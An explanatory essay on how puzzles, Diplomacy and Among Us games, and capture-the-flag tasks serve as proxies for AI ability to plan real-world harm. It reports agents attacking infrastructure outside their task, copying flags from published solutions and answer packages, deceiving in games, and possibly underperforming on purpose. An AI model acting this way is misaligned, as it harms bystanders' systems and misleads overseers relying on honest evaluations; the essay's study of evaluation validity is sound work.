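# Toy planning tasks as measures of the ability to plan real-world harm

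## How a test score becomes a claim about harmful planning

Toy planning tasks are small, scorable problems that researchers use to judge how well an AI system can plan. They include logic puzzles, board games and capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are security exercises in which a player finds a hidden string, the flag. They also include simulated environments such as cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks for safely trying multi-step attacks. AI developers and government institutes test new models partly to learn whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe or cause one by itself.

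Evaluators cannot let a model attempt real-world harm to find out whether it can plan it, so they use a proxy task, which is a safe, scorable substitute for the harmful activity. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the routine behind the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer acts, for instance by withholding it until the risk has been dealt with. If it fails, the developer usually assumes that the model is safe enough, often without stating that assumption.

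Getting from a solved puzzle to a claim about catastrophic harm takes a good deal of reasoning. Errors in that reasoning can lead to overestimating or underestimating what a model could do in the real world.

### The parts of a harmful plan

Strategic harm is serious harm caused by a many-step plan that other people would try to stop if they noticed it. Serious harm caused without such a plan, such as by a drunk driver, is not strategic. Harmful planning ability is the ability to devise such a plan, revise it as events unfold, and complete it.

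A museum theft is a much smaller crime, but it has all the parts. The thieves choose an objective, including which painting to steal and what would count as getting away with it. They find options, most of which nobody has listed for them. They acquire means, such as money, a van, a buyer and perhaps an accomplice on the staff. They anticipate opposition from guards, police and one another. Then they execute the plan and revise it when something goes wrong. If the van breaks down, for example, they might take a different painting.

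A system can have some of these parts without the others. A chess program anticipates its opponent's moves very well but does not choose its objective, because the rules supply one. A system that lacks some of the parts can still be dangerous if the person using it has the rest, so the parts it needs depend on who else is involved. Evaluators call the system's contribution uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with it than with the tools they already have. Tests of ability do not measure whether a model is inclined to do harm.

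OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, includes something close to this ability in its definition of Critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition, which a model meets by satisfying either of two conditions. The first is that it can find flaws still unknown to defenders and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems and without human intervention. The second is that, when someone gives it nothing more specific than a high-level goal, it can "devise and execute" a novel attack strategy from start to finish against a hardened target.

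The "devise and execute" condition covers most of the museum thieves' list. The model has to find options itself because a novel strategy cannot come from a recipe. A hardened target implies opposition. Carrying out an attack from start to finish will usually require acquiring means and changing course along the way. The model is given only the outline of an objective.

In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. The evidence OpenAI reported is mainly about finding flaws and building exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In each case, someone had already chosen the target. This evidence was enough for the classification because a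 model has to meet only one of the level's conditions. Showing that a model meets the "devise and execute" condition would be harder.

### Constructs and criteria

Psychological testers faced the same difficulty long ago. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) describes an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something he does care about. The real-world outcome that a proxy should predict is called the criterion. The employer can give the test, wait, and see whether the high scorers turn out to be the good workers.

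Anxiety and intelligence cannot be checked this way, because no single outcome settles how much of them a person has. Cronbach and Meehl called such attributes constructs. Here, a construct is the ability that a test aims to measure and that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct. Cronbach and Meehl held that it needs investigating whenever no criterion seems entirely adequate.

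Tests of harmful planning ability are hard to validate against real outcomes, because catastrophes planned by AI systems are too rare to correlate with test scores and researchers will not cause more of them to get data. Measurement may still be possible without a good criterion. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold, a poor criterion. Measurements then became more regular (melting points, for instance, hardly varied), a theory of heat explained why, and the thermometer became a better measure of temperature than touch. Tests of AI systems have not reached that stage. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measurement to Meaning* that the field still lacks an explicit account of how its constructs relate to one another and to observable things.

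Without a decisive criterion, investigators gather several kinds of evidence:

- Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the whole of the ability, including parts that are awkward to score, such as acquiring means.
- Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast later outcomes.
- Convergent validity is the degree to which scores agree with other measures of the same ability.
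- Discriminant validity is the degree to which scores stay independent of things that ought to be separate, such as a memory for published solutions.

Factor models, which look for a few underlying abilities behind many scores, can help with the last two.

The psychologist Samuel Messick later brought all such evidence under the single heading of construct validity. He also named two threats to it: a test can leave out part of the construct, and its scores can depend on something outside the construct. A puzzle may have both problems if it involves no other people and is easier for anyone who has seen many puzzles.

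Salaudeen and colleagues add that validity depends on the claim as well as on the test. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is decent evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The wider the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the stronger the evidence has to be, so a score that doesn't support an ambitious claim may still support a modest one.

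### One flag, followed to a decision

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, describes a practical way to examine the gaps between a test score and the claims based on it in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The tester writes down each inference between a performance and the decision based on it, and the assumption each inference needs, then looks for evidence on the most doubtful assumptions. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who test doctors and nurses, explain the four inferences that Kane usually names: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Kane meant these as examples, not a checklist, according to *The interpretation-use argument*, but they suit toy planning tasks well.

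Scoring turns what the model did into an observed score, here a 1 in a results file. This assumes that the model got the flag by using the skill the designers meant to test, but models sometimes find flags without any exploit. A model may also attack systems around the test. After agents running a cyber evaluation had compromised an outside company's systems, OpenAI built tests to see whether a model would attack nearby infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of these tests with its production safeguards off, and Astra in none. A 1 earned through such an attack would overstate the model's skill at the assigned task and might well understate what it can do outside that task.

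Generalization is the step from the observed score to the expected score on similar tasks. It assumes that the tasks tested are representative of their kind and new to the model. A single flag is weak evidence, because a model that solves only one in twenty such tasks still has a 5% chance of solving the one it is given. Even a score of 24 flags out of 40, or 60%, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The tasks may not be new to the model, however. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen ExploitBench's material before, so it assembled an additional set of 20 serious flaws that had been disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

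Most of the problems arise in extrapolating from the expected score on similar tasks to performance in the world. Barnett and Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), give the example of a system that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard test set. The system should score about the same on further questions from that set, but real attackers do not draw their problems from a standard set. Extrapolating assumes that whatever decides success in the test also decides it outside. The designers of a CTF task plant one weakness so that the task can be solved, and every player knows that it exists. A real network may have no weakness that the model can exploit, or it may have a dozen.

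When a test score is used to estimate real-world harm, its meaning depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed is therefore almost certain to succeed eventually, but one whose first failure brings in the police has only a 5% chance.

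The decision step connects performance in the world to an action, such as releasing the model, restricting it, or stopping its training. It assumes that the performance is a sound basis for the action, given the consequences of being wrong. Cook and Hatala illustrate this with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Its results are reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but many doctors no longer recommend it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and often to treatment that doesn't help the patient. Similarly, one recovered flag might justify closer monitoring, which takes few resources, but not a long halt to training.

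An inference can be sound even if a later one fails. For example, the claim that a model solves most tasks of this kind may be well supported, while the claim that it could break into a defended company is a guess.

Medical educators face the extrapolation problem too, since, as Cook and Hatala remark, people rarely care about a trainee's performance in a simulator for its own sake. But educators can compare that performance with the trainee's later work on the ward. Such comparisons are uncommon in AI research, even when they would be safe to make. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, using 29 expert reviewers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% came with a comparison to a more realistic setting.

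The 53.4% figure is generous because the reviewers accepted modest evidence, including authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. Bean and colleagues also found that only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out tests that AI companies publish without peer review, including many tests for dangerous abilities, and those may be better or worse. Still, most of the benchmarks it covers measured harmless things, such as reasoning or writing code, for which a realistic comparison would have been fairly easy to arrange. Evaluators of harmful planning have a harder job and little established practice to borrow from.

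### Passing and failing

People use test scores to argue that a system has an ability because it succeeded, or lacks one because it failed. Barnett and Thiergart accept the first argument, within limits, because completing a task sets a lower bound on a system's capabilities. They don't accept the second in general. A failed test sets no upper bound, because the same model might succeed with more training or a better harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a budget during a test).

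In an older example, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type in CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a different harness, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The gain came from elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, so the original 5% was far below the model's limit.

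The choice of proxy task matters as well as elicitation. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure at a proxy is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. Inferring danger from success requires the converse assumption, that any model able to do the proxy can also do the dangerous task. Failure is therefore more informative on an easy proxy, and success on a hard one. Many toy tasks are easier than the real task because no defender is watching, but harder because there is only one route to the goal, so they may not support either inference very well.

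Messick made a related point with a dictated spelling test. If a child writes nothing, a report that the child failed the test is correct, but a report that the child cannot spell might be false, because the child may be deaf or may not have been paying attention.

Even so, a failure is some evidence that the ability is absent, and a little arithmetic helps in weighing Barnett and Thiergart's case. Let *s* be the chance that a system with the ability passes the test, and *f* the chance that a system without it passes. By Bayes's rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the ability is present by *s*/*f*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). Suppose *s* is 0.3 because elicitation is poor, and *f* is 0.01 because shortcuts are rare. A pass then raises the odds thirtyfold, while a failure lowers them by less than a third. If better elicitation raises *s* to 0.95, a failure cuts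 the odds to about a twentieth of what they were. Shortcuts make a pass weaker evidence. If *s* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.2, a pass raises the odds by only half.

Success is good evidence of an ability if the model solved the task as intended, which keeps *f* low. Failure is good evidence that the ability is absent only if elicitation was adequate and the task was no harder than the real one, which keeps *s* high. But nobody knows *s*. Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. Without one, evaluators who find a failure reassuring are relying on their own judgement of how thorough they were.

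How much it matters that a test can understate a model's ability depends on who would be doing the planning. For human misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker would, even if they don't find its true limit. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, since evaluators can use versions without safety training and can train a model further for the dangerous task. They doubt that current evaluations achieve this, and the advantage largely disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A model acting on its own is a harder case because it might use abilities that no tester had found. A model may also deliberately underperform in a test.

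### Four gaps

Between toy tasks and strategic harm, the extrapolation has four main gaps to cross. Real plans are open-ended: nobody guarantees that a solution exists or supplies a list of moves. They involve people who respond. They often need tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard or impossible to write down. And they last a long time. A gap can bias a score in either direction. Defenders make the real task harder than a test without them, for example, and accomplices can make it easier. Over a long plan mistakes accumulate, but the planner also has time to repair them. Each kind of toy task typically leaves out something different:

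| Gap | Puzzles and games | Capture-the-flag tasks | Simulated environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-endedness | Choosing an objective; finding moves that the rules do not provide | Choosing a target; doubt about whether any way in exists | Resources and routes that the designers did not build |
| People who respond | Accomplices and targets in most games; opponents who break the rules | Defenders who notice and adapt; people to persuade or deceive | People with purposes of their own, where the designers use scripts or leave people out |
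| Tacit knowledge | Skill with physical things; a feel for a particular trade | Practical familiarity with how a real organisation works | Equipment and materials that misbehave in ways nobody programmed |
| Duration | Weeks of waiting; circumstances that change between moves | Keeping up a plan, and staying unnoticed, after the first success | Mistakes with lasting costs, since testers can reset the environment |

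## Puzzles and games: planning with known rules

A puzzle gives its player most of what the museum thieves had to work out for themselves. It has a fixed goal, a list of legal moves, and a known result for each move. The player can see when the puzzle is finished and can start again after a mistake. Chess has the same features but adds an opponent.

Known rules make puzzles convenient for testing AI systems. A short program can check every move of an answer, and a designer can make the puzzle harder by adding another piece. However, a puzzle tests only the ability to find the right sequence of moves after somebody has done the rest of the planning, and some puzzles hardly test even that.

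### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. To free the largest disk, the player must move the *n* − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. The largest disk then moves once, and the other *n* − 1 go back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the minimum number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1 and M(1) = 1, so M(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, and twenty need 1,048,575.

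A solution to the Tower of Hanoi can be long without being hard to find, because a short rule determines every move. On the first move and every second move after it, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction and returning to the first peg after the last. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On the other moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Following this rule never requires looking ahead or choosing between options. A large puzzle can take hundreds of times as many moves as a chess problem that asks for mate in three, but the chess player has to allow for every reply.

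### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Apple researchers used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in an argument about whether AI systems can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on each puzzle at a range of sizes. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there too. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each size of each puzzle.

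Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

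*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot get across with a boat for three, and the models scored zero on them. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they point out that most of the models' failures began at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

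Lawsen also argued that long answers exceed output limits. At about ten tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per move, a 64,000-token limit is enough for a 12-disk solution, but the collapse came well before 12 disks. In a corrected version, Lawsen accepted this and argued instead that models cut long answers short, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

The evidence is mostly against this explanation. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came after about 40. Stopping early would not cause an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports failures on the Tower of Hanoi even though no answer reached the length limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) kept each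 answer short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled from about eight disks.

They got a very different result on River Crossing. Using only solvable puzzles, they found that Gemini could get 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The Apple researchers had used the number of pairs to set the difficulty, but that number was a poor guide to how hard a puzzle was.

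Small errors may explain much of the Tower of Hanoi collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test with ten disks labelled at random, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the decline fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. Such a decline can look sudden. A system that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never.

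Shojaee and colleagues reject a similar explanation because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. This doesn't settle the question, since a model can make slips without that randomness. But accumulated slips don't easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after only about four moves in River Crossing.

If slips are the problem, checking each move should fix it, and on the Tower of Hanoi it does. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each call to the model produced one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer led by three votes. However, every prompt contained the strategy, because Meyerson and colleagues wanted to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. The result is therefore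 no evidence that the model can plan.

Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. His test has a related weakness, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and the models may have remembered the answer. Still, someone misusing a model would let it write programs, so a test that forbids this will understate what the person and the model could do together.

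Later models do better, but unevenly. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. A constant rate of errors also produces sudden collapse, so Utsho and colleagues are too quick to take collapse as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. They also marked any answer in the wrong format as a failure. Bean, Hafner and colleagues warn in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* that a model that is bad at formatting can seem incapable of many other things.

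The unevenness across puzzles is a more useful finding than the collapse, because if skill at one puzzle doesn't reliably predict skill at another, it probably doesn't reliably predict the ability to plan a crime either.

### Puzzles and everyday planning in people

Psychologists have more experience than AI researchers in comparing puzzles with real life. The Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi with coloured balls instead of disks, is a standard clinical test of planning. *Think Fast* (2026) includes 340 of these puzzles as a test for AI systems, each needing between one and seven moves. A person would need an estimated 1.2 to 46.2 seconds to plan a solution. The researchers calculated these times from published data and did not time anyone.

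The neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess showed in 1991 how much such tests can miss. They studied three people with damage to the frontal lobes of the brain, which are important for planning and self-control. According to *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning*, all three did well on a wide range of conventional tests but had marked difficulty with two new tasks that required them to organise their own behaviour and set priorities.

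In the Six Elements Test, participants had to attempt six tasks within a time limit, following certain rules about the order. They knew there wasn't time to finish everything, and nobody told them when to switch tasks. According to *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression*, patients with frontal damage could explain that they were supposed to switch between tasks, but they were much less likely than other people to do so, and more likely to break the rules.

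The other was the Multiple Errands Test, in which people go out to do a list of errands. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* reports Shallice and Burgess's criticism that the standard tests rarely require anyone to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks.

Three patients can show that good test scores and poor everyday planning sometimes go together, but not how often. Other results give more support to the standard tests. An abstract in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* describes patients with left frontal lobe damage who had problems on two of three conventional tests and on a version of the Six Elements Test. They failed the latter mainly by breaking its rules, though their strategies were sound. Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe's review of the wider literature, *The Ecological Validity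 of Neuropsychological Tests* (2003), concluded that many such tests predict everyday functioning moderately well. They predict it best when the test and the everyday outcome involve the same kind of skill.

Researchers have also studied whether practice at chess makes people better at anything else. Sala and Gobet's meta-analysis *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016) found that children who took chess lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation over those who did not, with more benefit in mathematics than in reading. But few of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the gain may come from the novelty and attention rather than the chess. Strong players do tend to be somewhat more able in general. Another meta-analysis, by Burgoyne and colleagues (2016), found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill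 and reasoning ability, so variation in one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

This evidence can't settle what a puzzle score means for an AI system. Human abilities tend to go together, so a good chess player is likely to be at least an average planner of journeys, but a chess program can beat every human player and be unable to plan a journey at all. A puzzle score can also understate what a system can do. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about logistics, business and crime, and may be better at planning a burglary than its scores on disk-and-peg puzzles suggest. Shallice and Burgess's patients show only that, in humans, the ability to solve puzzles can be separate from the ability to organise an afternoon. Researchers have to test language models to learn whether the same is true of them.

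### Games of negotiation and deception

Some games resemble strategic harm more closely because the players have to win one another's trust. In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, where no promise is binding, and then write down their moves, which all take effect at once. Players need allies to make progress but often gain by betraying them.

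In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning program. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit those moves. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

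In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games of Diplomacy between Cicero and human players and analysed the messages. Cicero consistently outplayed people, but it was limited as a persuader and a deceiver, and it seems to have won mostly through good tactics. A final score in Diplomacy therefore doesn't separate the persuasive skill a fraudster would need from tactical skill, which would be of little use to one.

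Cicero was built to play Diplomacy and learned from a large collection of human games. In 2025, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy and colleagues, showed that general language models could play without this preparation and that larger models tended to play better. The same year, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested 18 models in a text version of *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors kill the other players and try to talk their way out of suspicion. Models with more training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. But the victims were also language models, and an impostor that fools players who are bad at spotting lies might not fool a person.

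Even a game full of lies has limits that real deception does not. The rules fix who the players are, so nobody can recruit an outsider or call the police. This can make deception easier in a game than in life, because a suspicious player can't leave or check the story with a friend. But deception can also be harder in a game, because everyone at a Diplomacy board expects betrayal, while a confidence trickster's target usually doesn't expect to be deceived. Wargames and simulated crises relax some of these limits, but their designers still decide who can respond and how.

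### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that, unlike most puzzles, come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, tested them on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize published two results for it the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's reasoning between requests and condenses long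 conversations so that earlier work stays available.

The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than it scored at the maximum setting on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Some coverage compared scores across the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a large improvement, but the earlier model could do more than its score suggested. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a threefold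 gain for GPT-5.6 Sol when its harness retained reasoning and condensed long conversations.

The effect may not be limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product and needs independent checking. ARC Prize now lists the harness next to each ARC-AGI-3 score on its leaderboard.

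Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because it is the same for all of them. For judging what a model could help someone do, the relevant harness is the best one that person could get, which would include OpenAI's features because they come with its product.

The 99.9% result also has limits. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic, meaning the same move in the same position always has the same result, and that their goals are closed-ended. Astra had to discover the rules, but every game had rules to discover, and someone had made sure it could be won.

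## Capture-the-flag tasks: what a recovered flag shows

A capture-the-flag task also always has a solution, because its designer has planted a weakness that leads to the flag. Most of these tasks come from contests for human security specialists. A player might have to break a cipher, get into a website, or work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

Capture-the-flag tasks require skills that are far more useful to a criminal than moving disks between pegs, and a flag is easy to check. What a correct flag shows about the model's ability depends on how the model got it.

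### From challenge to score

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) describes a typical evaluation, which used Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from four contests. The model worked on an isolated computer, where it could enter commands and run Python programs, reading each result before choosing the next command. Most models had a computing budget of $2.10 per challenge, and a model that overspent failed. The model could submit up to three answers, and a program scored the attempt 1 if any of them matched the stored flag and 0 otherwise. Models attempted the whole set three times, so a final score was usually the average of 117 ones and zeros.

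GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on this test, but several models' scores depended heavily on the conditions. In one set of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 74.4% of the challenges, but would have solved only 55.6% with a $0.80 spending limit. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, was still solving new challenges after more than 800 commands.

Refusals had an even larger effect, because a refusal counts as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of its 117 runs and scored 9.4%. After the testers' account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks, the same model scored 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues point out that other things may have changed between the two sets of runs, but the 9.4% clearly measured the model's safeguards rather than its skill.

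### Flags without exploits

Matching a flag against the stored answer doesn't show how the model got it. The model may have read it in a file that the designer left open to anyone, remembered it from its training data, found it on a website, or guessed it.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, built a system called CTF-Abacus to tell these cases apart. It goes through the full record of a run, including the commands, their results, and the model's written reasoning. Milner and colleagues applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The models recovered 1,056 flags, and CTF-Abacus gave each one a provenance label, which describes how the model got it:

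- **Genuine solve:** the flag came from the target after the model had exploited a weakness.
- **Undemonstrated exploit:** the flag came from the target, but the record contains no exploit before it.
- **Looked up:** the flag came from an outside source, such as a published solution.
- **Agent reasoning:** the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning.

A program can find where a flag first appears, but deciding whether the model had already exploited the target takes judgement. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did this separately, without official solutions to compare the runs with. To check them, security researchers judged 92 cases again without seeing the verdicts. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" verdicts and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" verdicts, so the AI judges were somewhat less reliable when they found that a model had taken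 a shortcut. Milner and colleagues accept that on a trivial challenge a real exploit can look like a shortcut, and that even a human reviewer cannot always tell the two apart.

People also examined all 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and concluded that the model had properly worked out 115 and remembered nine.

Overall, verified exploits accounted for 72.9% of the recovered flags, ranging from 62% to 87% across benchmarks. The model had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning, and the remaining 16.2% had no adequate support. Most of the unsupported flags (151) were exposed, while the model had remembered or looked up 17.

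When Milner and colleagues counted only verified exploits, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. The models' ranking also changed. The pooled rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean an unchanged ranking.

This correction is probably too severe, because it also removes the flags that models worked out by reasoning. If the challenge is to decipher a message, a model that does so without running a program has the skill the designer wanted to test. In one challenge, all six models got the flag by reasoning, and the human reviewers accepted every case. Counting such flags raises the supported share to 83.8%. The change in order is also only weak evidence that some models are more prone to shortcuts, because the size of the correction depended mostly on the benchmark and hardly at all on the model.

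Evaluators have no quick way to filter out the unsupported flags. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that produced the flag. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the properly earned ones, so it could not usefully separate the two. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or reveal a flag that the designer failed to hide, so someone has to look at what came before it.

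In one of their cases, a shortcut concealed a fault in the test itself. Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the system it was supposed to attack because the network connection kept failing. It looked for code on the contest organisers' public website instead, found their solution, and copied the flag. The success was spurious, but if the model had given up, the evaluators would have recorded a failure on a challenge it had no chance to attempt.

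### Remembered and looked-up solutions

One way to stop models using old solutions is to test them on challenges that don't have any yet. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered AI agents in five live contests in 2025, using three models and two harnesses. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, which reuses challenges from contests held between 2017 and 2023. Agents had up to three attempts at each challenge in both cases, at about $3 an attempt.

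The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so neither score shows what current models can do. The gap between the scores has two possible causes. The models may have seen solutions to the older challenges in training, or the live challenges may have been harder. Contest ratings suggest the difficulty was broadly similar, but these ratings are crude, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the two causes. They also found that the three models ranked in the same order on both tests. Old challenges may therefore be good enough for comparing models even if they overstate what each one can do.

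When Lee and colleagues told the agents not to use prior knowledge of a challenge, the share of challenges solved on the old benchmark fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They attribute the fall mainly to the agents no longer using remembered solutions. But the researchers told the agents to rely only on their own reasoning, which may also have discouraged them from using general security knowledge.

The evidence of copying is much clearer. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent a web search tool, its success rate on the old benchmark rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 instances of cheating in the records, and in 63 the agent had copied the flag directly. In one case it downloaded the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers.

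Looking up techniques should not count against a model. Human contestants search the web for them, and Lee and colleagues regard this as a normal part of solving a challenge. An attacker would do the same. Unlike a copied flag, a published method for exploiting a known flaw can be used against any system that still has the flaw.

Remembered solutions are harder to detect than copied ones. A model that remembers a published method can carry it out command by command, and CTF-Abacus would label the result a genuine solve. The nine remembered flags that Milner's reviewers found are therefore only the cases where the model skipped the exploit and produced the answer. Live challenges handle this problem better, but only until someone publishes the solutions.

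### Ability that a test fails to bring out

Shortcuts make models look more capable than they are, but poor test conditions can make them look less capable. The six models that Milner and colleagues tested recovered the flag in a median of 36% of their Cybench runs. Five of those models had a median Cybench score of 73.5% in the study by Kassianik and colleagues. Budgets were similar in the two studies for most of the models. The harnesses were different, and at least one of Milner's runs had the network fault, but neither study was designed to explain the gap.

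Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to reduce this problem by offering prizes in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They suspected that a single team of evaluators would often miss the best way to use a model. On one benchmark they cite, earlier researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o, and Palisade's researchers raised this to 92% with five weeks of work on the harness.

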